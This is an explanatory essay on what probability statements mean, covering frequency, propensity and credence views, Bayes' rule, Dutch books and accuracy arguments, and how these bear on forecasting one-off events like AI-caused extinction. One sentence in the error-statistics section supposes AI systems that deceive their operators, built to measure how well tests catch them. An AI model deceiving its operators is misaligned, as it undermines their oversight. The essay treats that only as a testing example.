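# Probability as Degree of Belief, and Its Use in Forecasting One-Off Catastrophes

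## What a probability statement can mean

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how likely a claim is to be true or an event is to happen. Mathematicians have had standard rules for these numbers since the 1930s, but people still disagree about what the numbers describe. Some hold that a probability is a fact about the world, such as how often a certain kind of event happens. The Bayesian view is that it describes what a reasoner knows and expects. The two interpretations nearly always give the same number for dice, but the dispute matters more when people assign a probability to something that can happen only once, such as AI wiping out humanity.

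### A coin under a hand

Someone flips a coin, catches it and covers it. An onlooker, asked for the probability of heads, says 50%. The person who flipped it peeks, sees heads and says 100%. Neither has made a mistake, even though they are talking about the same coin.

The statistician David Spiegelhalter sets out this case in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist*, an essay first published in December 2024. He deliberately asks people for "your" probability rather than "the" probability. Before the flip, most people readily say 50–50. Afterwards they hesitate, then reluctantly give the same answer. Statisticians call the uncertainty before the flip aleatory, because nobody can know the outcome yet, and the uncertainty after it epistemic, because the outcome can be known but the onlooker doesn't know it. In slides for a talk at the Bank of England, Spiegelhalter (2025)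 describes uncertainty as a relationship between a subject and an object. The coin fits this description well because if one more person peeks, only that person's probability changes.

The probability someone gives before the flip also depends on what they know. Spiegelhalter sometimes uses a two-headed coin to show audiences that their 50% rested on trust in him. An ordinary coin isn't quite 50–50 either, for someone who saw which side was up at the start. In *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023) recorded 350,757 flips by 48 people. Heads came up 50.0% of the time, but the coin landed on its starting side 50.8% of the time, close to the 51% predicted by a physical model of wobbling coins. The same-side rate for individual flippers ranged from 48.7% to 60.1%. So an onlooker who saw heads facing up has grounds for giving heads nearly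 51%, and one who also knew that the flipper was the person with the 60.1% record might say 60%. The right frequency for this flip depends on which other flips count as similar, which philosophers call the reference class problem. Bartoš and colleagues point out that the flip obeys Newton's laws and looks random only because tiny differences in the throw change the result.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three main concepts that people express with the one word:

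- Physical probability, which holds whatever anyone thinks. A given radium atom will probably decay within 10,000 years. Some people mean a frequency by this, the share of cases of a given kind in which an outcome occurs. Others mean a chance, a probability that exists in the physical world and belongs to the single atom.
- Evidential support, or how strongly a body of evidence favours a claim. Given the geological data, California will probably have a major earthquake this decade.
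- Credence, a particular person's degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Somebody isn't sure that it will rain in Canberra this week but thinks it probably will.

These meanings of "probability" can give different numbers for the same covered coin without contradiction. Suppose the coin shows heads, and the onlooker has a lucky feeling and is 70% confident of heads. That 70% is the onlooker's credence, although their evidence supports heads only to degree 50%. The frequency of heads in flips like this one is also about 50%. The chance of heads, if there is such a thing, is now 100%, because the coin has landed.

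Evidential support is the hardest of the three to explain precisely, and the philosopher Timothy Williamson has argued that it reduces to neither of the others. A proposed law of nature may be improbable on present evidence even though its chance of being true is 1, and the evidence may count heavily against a hypothesis that everyone is irrationally certain of. Not everyone accepts that such support comes in definite amounts. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician who did much to found the theory of credence in the 1920s, objected to the logical version of this idea that he could not see the supposed relations himself, and that people who thought they saw them disagreed about them.

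### An urn and a landing on Mars

If an urn holds 400 white balls and 600 black ones, the probability of drawing a white ball is 40%, and anyone who doubts this can draw a hundred balls and count. *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, compares this with the probability that humans will land on Mars before 2050 and presents the sceptic's case. A probability of 45.11782% could be exactly and provably right for some urn, but a person who gave that figure for the Mars landing would sound ridiculous. The sceptic asks why a plain 45% is any better, and whether the forecaster is just making it up.

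In the urn example, all three concepts give the same number. The contents of the urn fix the frequency, the frequency is the evidence, and a sensible person's credence follows the evidence. In his essay, Spiegelhalter allows that it may be reasonable to speak of "the" probability in a few settings like this: roulette wheels, shuffled cards, dice, lottery balls, large collections of gas molecules, and the inheritance of genes. Elsewhere, he argues, people who state a probability are expressing their uncertainty rather than estimating a true value.

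Anyone forecasting when people will land on Mars has to weigh limited evidence by judgment, because there is no count of past cases to rely on. Space Daily's *NASA proposed Mars in the 1980s and Europe once aimed for 2033* (2026) explains that NASA has no official landing date. Elon Musk said in July 2026 that people would land in about five to seven years, while NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, spoke of 10 to 15 years with investment in nuclear propulsion. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported both remarks in *马斯克再次更新人类登陆火星时间表* (2026), and added that in 2020 Musk was "very confident" of a landing in 2026.

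Alexander replies that people make such judgments anyway, but in words rather than numbers. Suppose the head of an expert team reports that a landing by 2050 is "very unlikely". That is useful to know, but the same phrase describes reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by 2050, and these are plainly not all equally unlikely. A space agency might act differently at 5% than at 25%, and "unlikely" covers both. If anyone objects to calling the number a probability, he offers to call it a "shmrobability" and keep using it.

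This seems right about communication, since a number conveys a credence better than an adverb does. It doesn't follow that the number corresponds to a frequency or a chance of 45%, and Alexander's argument doesn't require that. He still has to explain how one such number can be better than another, and for that he turns to the record of good forecasters on questions that have already been settled.

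### The rules, and how evidence changes a probability

The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published the standard rules in 1933. In their elementary form there are three:

1. No probability is less than 0.
2. A claim that is bound to be true has probability 1.
3. If A and B cannot both be true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

It follows that P(not A) = 1 − P(A), so anyone whose credence in a Mars landing before 2050 is 45% should have a credence of 55% that there won't be one. Credences that follow the rules are called coherent. Credences of 5% and 95% would be just as coherent, because the rules fix starting values only for claims that are certain or impossible. The rules also don't settle what a probability is, since lengths and masses obey the same three rules once they are scaled to total 1.

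Conditional probability is the probability of one claim given another:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is above 0.

The University of Dundee's *Coin guess using Bayes' rule* has an example that extends the covered coin. One player tosses two fair coins, hides them, and tells the other player only that they did not both land tails. Three of the four equally likely results remain, and the first coin shows heads in two of them. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the first coin shows heads is 1/2 divided by 3/4, or 2/3. The guesser's probability has risen from 50% to 67% because the guesser has learned something, although the coins have not changed.

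Bayes' rule describes the same kind of change and is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so that 20% is odds of 1 to 4. A prior is a credence before taking a piece of evidence into account, and a posterior is the credence afterwards. The rule is then:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. *Bayesian Updating* (Orloff and Bloom, 2022), a set of MIT course notes, uses the example of a medical test. Half a percent of people have a disease. The test comes back positive for 99% of those who have it and for 2% of those who don't. How likely is someone who tests positive to have the disease?

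- Prior odds: 0.005 / 0.995, or 1 to 199.
- Bayes factor: 0.99 / 0.02, or 49.5.
- Posterior odds: 49.5 to 199, or about 1 to 4. That is a probability of about 20%.

The evidence has raised the odds of illness about fifty-fold, but the person is still probably healthy. When a claim starts out very improbable, its final probability depends heavily on the prior. Someone who began at even odds of being ill would have a 98% probability of illness after the same test result. Two people can therefore agree on how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim and still reach very different probabilities. Further evidence multiplies the odds again, but multiplying the separate Bayes factors is valid only when the pieces of evidence are independent of each other, both if the claim is true and if it is false.

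In the medical case, the prior of half a percent is a frequency, the share of the population that has the disease. Nobody has a comparable figure for a first Mars landing or the end of humanity. Bayes' rule can be applied to any prior, which is why much of the argument about one-off events is over which prior to use.

### What makes an event hard to test

A hard-to-test event is unrepeated, very rare or far off, so forecasts of it are hard to check. An event can have some of these difficulties without the others.

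The most familiar difficulty is that the event does not repeat. If a forecaster gives a 45% probability that humans will land on Mars by 2050, the outcome cannot show that 45% was wrong, whether or not they land. A presidential election has the same problem, but it is manageable because elections are eventually decided and forecasters answer many other questions too. After enough of them, anyone can check whether the events to which a forecaster gave 20% happened about a fifth of the time. This match between stated probabilities and outcomes is called calibration.

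This remedy is unavailable when the outcome is too far off. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. The question has an answer, but today's forecasters will not live to see it, so they cannot learn from their errors or be rewarded for being right.

Very small probabilities are hard to judge and hard to test, even when results come quickly. People get little practice with them, and *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes training forecasters in simulated worlds to judge probabilities below 1%. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a probability of 0.1% and another gives it 1%. If the disaster doesn't happen, the Bayes factor in favour of the lower forecast is about 1.01, which is almost no evidence. If they make the same two forecasts for each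 of a hundred unrelated disasters and none happens, the factor is still only about 2.5. Yet the tenfold difference between the forecasts could easily matter to someone deciding how much to spend on prevention.

If humans went extinct, there would also be nobody left to score the forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records that during the solar eclipse of August 1999 a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended. He probably could not have collected if he had won. The same problem affects a question on the forecasting site Metaculus by the user jzima (2017), *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, on which about 1,700 forecasters have arrived at 1%. The site is due to settle the question on 2 January 2100. Only a "no" can ever earn anyone points, so one user joked that the best strategy was to enter the lowest probability allowed.

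Commenters on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, debated how much that incentive matters. One took the joke as a reason for caution about the site's long-range numbers. Another replied that the user would almost certainly be dead by 2100, or the site gone, so even a slight concern for accuracy should outweigh the points. A rough calculation in the same thread put the probability that the points would ever matter to the user at about 1 in 10,000. The reply seems a good one for 2100, though the commenter who made it conceded that the worry is partly justified for nearer dates. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, another of Alexander's posts, the organisers of one tournament on extinction responded to the problem by tying most of the prize money to other things, including forecasts of intermediate steps such as a limited nuclear exchange.

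Extinction caused by AI would be a one-off event, perhaps a distant one, and if it happened no one could score the forecasts. People disagree about whether it is also improbable.

### Where the positions part

The main positions differ over which of the three concepts comes first. Frequentists keep the word "probability" for frequencies, so on a strict reading a one-off event has none. Propensity theorists hold that a single case can have a chance of its own, as a physical tendency. Subjective Bayesians such as the Italian actuary Bruno de Finetti, who wrote in capital letters that probability does not exist, hold that there are only personal credences, which must be coherent. The physicist E. T. Jaynes was stricter and held that two rational people with the same information should assign the same probability. On this sort of view, anyone who looks for the 50% inside the coin mistakes their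 own ignorance for a property of the coin, an error called the mind projection fallacy. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST”*, separates both men from Spiegelhalter, who concludes that probability probably doesn't exist in the everyday world but that it is often useful to act as if it did. Costa objects that this turns rules which de Finetti and Jaynes thought binding on any rational person into a convenience. The statistician Andrew Gelman objects, in *Why probability probably doesn’t exist* (2025), that what Spiegelhalter says about probability being a construction could be said of almost any area of mathematics. In practice, hardly anyone denies that people can have credences about one-off events and act on them. The sensible frequentist in Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"*, an online explainer, would happily take a good bet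 on the 2016 American election, and only insists that such reasoning has no place in a scientific journal. The camps disagree about whether such a number has any authority beyond the person who holds it, and about what could make one coherent number better than another.

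## The view that probability is a frequency or a physical tendency

An insurer can count how many healthy 40-year-old men die before they turn 41. A rival firm can repeat the count and should get about the same figure. The answer doesn't depend on who is asking, and two people who disagree about it know what would settle the matter. People who identify probability with frequency want every probability to be like this. Credences, by contrast, can differ from person to person, as with the covered coin.

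### Venn and von Mises

The English logician John Venn developed this idea in the nineteenth century. Earlier writers had treated the probability of an event as the degree of belief it is rational to have in it. According to the encyclopedia entry *Venn, John (1834–1923)*, Venn identified probability with how often such events occur in the class they belong to. He wrote of the shares of boys and girls among births that "probability is nothing but that proportion".

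The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several odd results of defining probability as actual frequency, if the definition is taken literally. A coin that is never tossed has no probability of heads. A coin tossed once has a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, however well balanced it is, and a coin tossed an odd number of times can't be fair. Philosophers call the trouble with unrepeated events the problem of the single case.

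The mathematician Richard von Mises, in *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, an address from 1940, avoided some of these results by idealising. His theory deals with endless sequences of results from a repeated experiment, which he called collectives. A collective has to meet two conditions:

- As the sequence gets longer, the share of each result settles towards a limit.
- The limit stays the same in any endless part of the sequence that someone picks out by a rule using only the earlier results. This rules out gambling systems. Betting only after three losses, for example, won't change the share of wins.

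In von Mises's theory, the probability of a result is the limit of its relative frequency in the collective. He wrote in *Probability, Statistics and Truth* that the theory's only purpose is to derive new probabilities from initial ones. For example, if a player wins single games with probability p, the probability of winning a best-of-three match is p³ + 3p²(1 − p), so a player who wins 60% of games wins about 65% of matches. The initial probability, here 60%, has to come from observation.

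It follows that a single event has no probability of its own. Von Mises wrote that the phrase "probability of death" "has no meaning at all for us" when applied to one man alone, even if a doctor knows everything about his health. One reason is that the same event can belong to several collectives and have a different probability in each. He also declined to give a probability that Napoleon was a historical person rather than a solar myth. He did not object to people saying "probably" about such things in conversation, just as physicists don't mind the everyday use of "energy". The position still has defenders. Yap (2022), in a paper for a conference on teaching statistics, calls von Mises's maxim "first the collective, then the probability" still "forcefully relevant".

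Critics asked why the theory needed endless sequences when all real ones end. Von Mises answered that geometry uses infinite straight lines although every actual line is finite. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it weakens the claim that people can check a probability, because they can't observe a limit, and any finite run of results is logically compatible with any limit. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, von Mises's strict definition would make "probability of death" meaningless even for a billion people. In practice, frequencies do tend to settle down over long runs, well enough for insurers to use them.

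### Popper's propensities

The philosopher of science Karl Popper held the frequency view for years but gave it up in the 1950s (Rosenthal 2006, *Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability*). He wanted to make sense of the probabilities that quantum mechanics gives for single events, such as a 50% probability that a particular radium atom will decay within 1,600 years.

Popper's main argument, in *Realism and the Aim of Science* (1996), uses a long series of throws with a loaded die that lands on six a quarter of the time, with two or three throws of a fair die mixed in. The frequency of sixes in the whole series is 1/4, and so few extra throws can't change it, but the probability of a six on each fair throw is clearly 1/6. A frequentist can reply that these throws also belong to another sequence, the throws of a fair die. But three throws can't produce a frequency of 1/6, so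 that sequence has to be mostly imaginary, and the frequentist must explain why it should count for more than the real one. Popper's answer was that those throws came from a fair die. He concluded that a probability belongs to the conditions that generate a result, as a physical tendency or "propensity", so an event can have a probability even if it happens only once.

The propensity belongs to the whole arrangement, including the coin, the flipper and the surface. A coin tossed onto soft mud can land on its edge, which lowers the probability of heads even though the coin is the same. The coin-flipping data described earlier fit this view well, since the same-side rate varied between flippers.

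Popper also used the dice example to argue against the Bayesian view. Suppose a gambler knows that three of the throws use a fair die but not which three. The gambler can reasonably bet on every throw at close to 1/4, despite knowing that the probability is 1/6 for three of them. Popper concluded that "probability" can't mean a reasonable betting rate given what one knows. A Bayesian can accept the example and reply that the gambler has a credence of about 1/4 for each unidentified throw and would change it to 1/6 on learning that the die was fair. This reply allows for both chances and credences, and many Bayesians hold that a credence should match a known chance.

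According to Popper, people can measure a propensity by repeating the conditions and counting the outcomes, which is easy for dice. The philosopher Donald Gillies, in *Varieties of propensity* (2000), separates two kinds of theory. On a long-run theory, a fair die has a very strong tendency to land on three in about a sixth of many throws. On a single-case theory, it has a weak tendency, of strength 1/6, to land on three this time. Gillies prefers the long-run kind and objects that nobody can test statements about single-case propensities. His objection is a problem for anyone who wants to use propensities to give one-off events a probability, because only the single-case kind applies to an event that no one can repeat.

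Propensities also fit badly with reasoning from evidence. In the medical example, a sick patient has a 99% propensity to test positive, and Bayes' rule gives a 20% probability that someone who tests positive is sick. The 20% makes sense as a frequency among people who test positive, or as a credence, but hardly as a propensity, because a positive result has no tendency to make the patient sick. The philosopher Paul Humphreys used cases like this to argue that propensities don't obey the standard rules of probability.

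The philosopher David Lewis proposed a different account of chance that avoids part of the single-case problem. He identified chances with the probabilities in whichever true theory of the world best combines simplicity, strength and fit with what happens. If only one atom of a certain kind ever exists, a general law about atomic decay can still give it a chance of decaying. This works for a unique event that falls under a well-established law, but nobody has such a law for the effects of advanced AI.

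### Probabilities of methods

Scientists mostly encounter the frequency view in a form that doesn't need probabilities of single cases. The statistician Jerzy Neyman attached probabilities to methods of drawing conclusions. For instance, the method for calculating a 90% confidence interval produces a range that contains the true value in 90% of uses.

An example from von Mises, restated here in concrete terms, shows clearly what the 90% applies to. A machine has a hidden limit between 0 and 1, and it produces a number at random between 0 and that limit. An observer always states that the limit lies between the number and ten times the number. The statement is false only when the number falls in the lowest tenth of the machine's range, so the observer needs no prior to be right 90% of the time, whatever the limit is.

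If the number is 0.3, the observer states that the limit is between 0.3 and 3, which is certain to be true because the limit can't exceed 1. If the number is 0.05, the observer states that the limit is between 0.05 and 0.5, and how far to trust that statement depends on which limits are common among such machines. If every machine had a limit of 1, all statements based on numbers below 0.1 would be false. The method is right 90% of the time, but 90% is the wrong figure for either of these statements. Von Mises adds that the two approaches normally converge as data accumulate, so the choice between them matters most when data are scarce.

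The philosopher Deborah Mayo has developed Neyman's approach into a general account of evidence, which she calls error statistics. On her account, evidence supports a claim if the claim has passed a severe test, meaning one that would very probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. The probability describes how well the test catches errors, since the claim itself is either true or false. For example, researchers could evaluate a test of the claim that an AI system won't deceive its operators by building some systems that do deceive and counting how often the test catches them. They would learn something useful about the test without putting a probability on the claim or on extinction.

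A speaker in *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, an online dialogue, defends the frequentist approach as picking a method that seems sensible and then working out what guarantees it has. The other speaker replies that many ordinary scientists will give the Bayesian meaning if asked what a confidence interval means. They want to know how likely the claim is, which they can't learn from the method's error rate.

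An estimation rule that is right on average can also give a poor estimate in a particular case. Arbital's *Probability interpretations* describes a coin of unknown bias that lands heads twice and tails once. A frequentist might estimate the coin's frequency of heads as 2/3, the observed share, because this rule gives the right answer on average over many repetitions. But the same rule would give 100% after three heads, and it gives zero for human extinction because extinction has never happened.

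### Which past cases count

Suppose someone wants to know the probability that a particular country will leave the eurozone. There are several frequencies to choose from:

- Of the 21 countries that have adopted the euro, none has left.
- Of the 28 countries that belonged to the European Union before the Brexit vote, one has left the Union.
- Of the 14 republics that shared the rouble with Russia when the Soviet Union broke up, all 14 had left it by 1995.

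The counts are all correct, but they give frequencies ranging from 0% to 100%. The rouble seems a poor comparison because the state behind it had collapsed, but the reason for looking outside the eurozone is to learn what happens to shared currencies under strain. Narrowing the class makes the cases more alike but leaves fewer of them, until the only member is the country itself, which hasn't left yet.

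This is the same reference class problem as with the coin flips. Von Mises accepted it as a consequence of his theory, in which every probability is relative to a collective. Popper's requirement that the cases share the same generating conditions rules out some silly classes, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia's example of the entry's author, the Eiffel Tower, a sandcastle and Mount Everest, half of which are under seven feet tall. But someone still has to decide which conditions matter. Popper could safely ignore a rainstorm in Borneo when considering a coin tossed in London, but it is much less clear whether he could ignore a eurozone country's debt, its election results or its neighbours' troubles when considering that country.

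Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem affects Bayesians too, although they sometimes present it as a problem only for frequentists. A Bayesian who requires only coherence avoids the problem, but can give the euro exit any probability and so gets no guidance. Most Bayesians also hold that credences should follow known frequencies, so they have to choose among the same reference classes.

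Bayesians usually reply that nobody has to pick a single class. The forecaster should use everything they know, treat each of the three frequencies as evidence, and give more weight to the ones that seem most relevant. This advice is sensible and produces an answer, but it replaces the choice between classes with a choice of weights, which two careful people may make differently. A similar dispute has come up in medicine, where Jonathan Fuller proposed treating probabilities for individual patients as credences, partly to avoid such difficulties. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, objects that this misses the real problem of deciding what objective considerations to use.

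*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem when someone is predicting large numbers of individual cases, but can't solve it for one case alone. Extinction from AI is a single case, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have used the problem to criticize forecasts of it.

### The probability of extinction from AI

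What "the probability of extinction from AI" means depends on which version of the view one holds:

- For Venn, it would be the share of similar cases that ended in extinction. Nobody has observed a civilisation that built highly advanced AI and then counted its survivors, so the probability is undefined. If humanity's own case were the whole class, the figure would be 0 or 1, and known only afterwards.
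- For von Mises, the phrase has no mathematical meaning, because the event belongs to no collective.
- On a long-run propensity theory, it is undefined unless someone can describe repeatable conditions that would produce it.
- On a single-case propensity theory, there may be a true number, but no one can rerun the century to measure it. Lewis held that determinism leaves no room for chances between 0 and 1, so in a deterministic world the number would already be one or the other.
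- In error statistics, extinction gets no probability, though tests of particular AI systems can have known error rates.

The single-case theory comes closest to what people seem to mean when they ask for "the" probability of doom. Arbital gives the example of a betting market that puts a candidate at 60% one week and 80% the next. On this theory, the candidate's real chance probably didn't change that fast, so the market can't be a very good measure of it. The same would apply to forecasts of extinction that jump after a week of AI news. A Bayesian wouldn't find the jump odd, provided the news was informative.

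### The election ticket

Bayesians challenge the claim that one-off events have no probability by pointing to bets that its proponents would accept. In Arbital's example, a frequentist is willing to pay $1 in June 2016 for a ticket that pays $20 if Hillary Clinton wins the election. The ticket is worth buying only if Clinton's probability of winning is above 5%, so the buyer seems to have a probability in mind.

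The buyer has some confidence in a Clinton win and acts on it, which counts against the claim that degrees of confidence in single events are meaningless. Von Mises could accept this, because he allowed the everyday use of "probable" and only excluded it from the mathematics. We also can't infer a definite number from the purchase, since it is consistent with 10%, 50% or 90%. None of these numbers has to be a fact about the election.

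A frequentist can even defend the purchase in terms of frequencies. Candidates in Clinton's position in the polls win far more often than one time in twenty, so someone who regularly buys such tickets will make money. The same defence works for Arbital's example of a bet on the 98,765th decimal digit of pi, which loses $1 if the digit isn't zero and pays $20 if it is. The digit is fixed and has no chance or frequency of its own, but a person who took the bet on many unknown digits would win about a tenth of the time and come out well ahead.

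This defence doesn't work for extinction. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so the nearest equivalent to betting is paying for prevention, and a government has to decide how much to pay whether or not it believes in probabilities for single events. To defend the spending as a good habit, a frequentist would need a run of similar decisions with known results. They could cite past spending on nuclear safety, pandemics or the millennium bug, but these wouldn't all lead to the same conclusion.

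## The view that probability is a personal degree of belief

In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti independently developed a theory of probability based on how confident people are when they act, whether or not they have a frequency to go on. Ramsey wrote his essay "Truth and Probability" in Cambridge in 1926 but died in 1930, before it was published. De Finetti had written out the same basic ideas in Italy by April 1928 and, according to Gillies's *The subjective theory*, published them first. In 1954, the American statistician Leonard Savage turned their approach into a general theory of decision. All three held that people's choices reveal their degrees of belief, and that reason requires those degrees of belief to be coherent.

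Ramsey only partly rejected the frequency view. He began his essay by allowing that statisticians, who mostly meant frequencies by "probability", and logicians, who mostly didn't, might be talking about different things. Suppes (2006), in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*, points out that Ramsey endorsed the frequency theory for use in physics and denied only that it could serve as a logic of partial belief. This removes much of the apparent conflict with von Mises, who allowed people to say "probably" about single events in conversation. They still differ over whether such talk has strict rules, as Ramsey thought it did. De Finetti, who denied that physical chances exist, conceded less. Elliot (2019), in *On De Finetti's Philosophy of Probability*, explains that de Finetti treated a frequency as evidence that can help people make up their minds, but not as a probability.

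### Measuring belief through choice

Ramsey concluded that the strength of a belief is the extent to which someone is prepared to act on it. He had first considered measuring a belief by how strongly a person feels it, but rejected this because "no one feels strongly about things he takes for granted". For example, people are sure that the bread they eat won't poison them, but they have no strong feeling about it.

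One of his examples is a traveller at a crossroads who thinks one road is probably right but could cross a field to ask somebody. Suppose the wrong road would delay the traveller by an hour. If they would spend at most 15 minutes asking, their credence in the road they favour is 75%, because a 25% chance of losing 60 minutes is an average loss of 15 minutes.

De Finetti measured credences with bets. A person names a price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, and someone else then decides whether the person must buy or sell the ticket at that price. The person would name a low price if they knew they would be buying and a high one if they knew they would be selling. Since they don't know, the safest price to name is the one they think fair. If that is 60 cents, their credence in rain is 0.6. Gillies reports that de Finetti had his students name prices for Italian football matches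 and invited the porter to join in. The porter nearly always did best, because he knew the most about football.

Cash bets measure belief imperfectly, because large stakes frighten people and, as Ramsey noted, people may not bother to think about tiny ones. Ramsey therefore measured stakes in utility, which is how much a person values each outcome. Gillies considers a satisfactory measure of utility virtually impossible and prefers modest cash bets. De Finetti started with cash but moved towards utility, and in one of his last papers he gave up betting as the foundation. He had come to think that bets belong to the theory of games, since each player has to think about the opponent. He preferred to grade stated probabilities with a scoring rule, a formula applied once the outcome is known.

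Savage's method measures a person's credence using only their choices between bets. Suppose someone chooses between a ticket that wins a prize if it rains and one that wins the same prize if a ball drawn from an urn is white. If they prefer the rain ticket when 50% of the balls are white and the urn ticket when 70% are, their credence in rain is between 50% and 70%. The value of the prize doesn't matter, as long as they would value it equally in either case.

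Savage also proved that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, they choose as if they had one coherent set of credences and were maximising expected utility. One condition is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C doesn't prefer C to A. Another is that someone who would buy a house if they knew which party would win an election, whichever party it was, would also buy it without waiting for the result. The theorem shows only that the numbers fit the person's choices, not that the person has those numbers in their head.

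### Two tickets on the rain

Nothing so far prevents a person from naming prices that guarantee them a loss. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. They will pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one that returns $1 if it stays dry. Exactly one ticket will win, so a bookmaker who sells them both takes in $1.20 and pays out $1, and the buyer loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If the two credences were 0.4 each, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from them for 80 cents and collect $1.

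Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. By the Dutch book theorem, a bookmaker can construct one against anybody whose betting prices break the rules of probability. The theorem alone gives no reason to follow the rules, because people who follow them might also be open to a Dutch book. Hájek points out in *Dutch Book Arguments* that anyone who breaks the rules will eventually die, but that this is no reason to follow them, since everyone else will die too. The argument therefore also needs the converse theorem, which John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman separately proved in 1955, that no finite set of bets at prices that follow the rules guarantees a loss.

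If someone's credences are 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, no combination of bets at those prices guarantees the bookmaker a profit. If we multiply the bookmaker's gain in rain by 0.6 and the gain in dry weather by 0.4, the results always add up to zero, so the two gains can't both be positive.

The argument also covers conditional probability. Imagine someone who has these three credences about a Mars expedition:

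- 50% that it will launch,
- 80% that it will land if it launches,
- 50% that it will launch and land.

Someone might give an expedition a 50% chance of launching, an 80% chance of landing if it launches, and a 50% chance of doing both. The last figure should be 40%, which is 80% of 50%. A bookmaker can sell this person a ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if the expedition launches and lands, and buy two tickets from them. One costs 80 cents and pays $1 if the expedition lands, with a refund if it never launches. The other costs 40 cents and pays 80 cents if it launches. The person loses 10 cents whether the expedition lands, launches but fails to land, or never launches. The same rule applies to anyone who estimates the probability of a catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to it.

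David Lewis extended the argument to changes of belief. Someone who plans to respond to evidence in any way other than by Bayes' rule can be led to accept a series of bets, some before the evidence arrives and some after, that together guarantee a loss. Fewer philosophers accept this version. David Christensen objected that a husband and wife can disagree, and so jointly lose money to a bookmaker, without either being irrational. He thought the same might be true of one person at two times. Bayesians can reply that the plan exists at a single time, so a person who adopts it is already inconsistent.

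### What a sure loss proves

*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) identifies two assumptions behind the rain example. One is that a person with credence 0.6 ought to pay 60 cents for the $1 ticket. The other is that the fair price of a bundle of tickets is the sum of their separate prices. Critics have attacked both assumptions, as well as the inference from losing money to being irrational.

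The simplest objection is that the person can refuse to bet. They may never meet a bookmaker who wants to exploit them, and a possible loss isn't much of a reason to change one's mind. Hájek compares changing one's mind for this reason to avoiding Venice because one might die painfully there. Ramsey's defenders, among them Brian Skyrms and Brad Armendt, answer that the loss only illustrates the fault. The two rain tickets together are worth exactly a dollar in any weather. Someone who would pay $1.20 for them values the same thing differently depending on how the seller describes it, which is a fault even if nobody ever exploits it.

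This reply assumes that a bundle is worth the sum of its parts, which is not always true. In Hájek's example, a person needs a bus fare. Two prizes that are each too small to cover the fare may be nearly worthless separately but valuable together. The problem largely disappears when the stakes are small and nothing special depends on them, but then the argument covers only those cases.

Hájek also pointed out that the rain example works in reverse. The person with two credences of 0.6 would sell both tickets for $1.20 and pay out only $1, gaining 20 cents for certain. If a possible sure loss counts against incoherence, a possible sure gain should count in its favour. He solves this by assuming that people accept any bet that seems fair or favourable to them. Coherent people can then also take sure gains when offered them, but they never accept a sure loss. For example, someone with coherent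 credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would also sell the two tickets at 60 cents each.

Coherence also requires more logical knowledge than anyone has. If the rules require certainty about every mathematical truth, a credence of 10% that the 98,765th digit of pi is zero is incoherent, and a bookmaker who had computed the digit could make a guaranteed profit from it. Yet 10% is a better answer than complete confidence in a wild guess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* uses similar cases to question whether rational credences must always obey the rules. For people with limited time and ability, coherence seems to be an ideal to aim at, and it is most binding when the logical connection is obvious, as it is between rain and no rain.

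Finally, a practical disadvantage may not be an intellectual mistake. Christensen imagined a Bayesian Thought Police that tortures anyone who violates the rules of probability. People would then have an excellent reason to be coherent, but that reason would have nothing to do with whether their beliefs were reasonable. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) rejects every argument that judges beliefs or preferences by the choices they lead to. Someone who agrees needs an argument for coherence that doesn't depend on losing money.

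### The accuracy argument

Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, offered one. The aim of belief is truth, so a credence is better the closer it is to 1 if the claim is true, or to 0 if the claim is false. One way to measure the error is to square each credence's distance from the correct value and add the squares. If it rains, the person with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain has an error of (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If it stays dry, the two terms swap and the total is the same.

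| Credence in rain, in no rain | Error if it rains | Error if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.0002 | 1.9602 |

Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 are therefore more accurate than 0.6 and 0.6 whether or not it rains, and the person can work this out without knowing which will happen. On a graph with credence in rain on one axis and credence in no rain on the other, the point (1, 0) represents rain, (0, 1) represents no rain, and coherent credences lie on the straight line between them. The point (0.6, 0.6) is off this line, and moving it to the nearest point on the line, (0.5, 0.5), brings it closer to both ends. A point already on the line can move closer to one end only by moving farther from the other.

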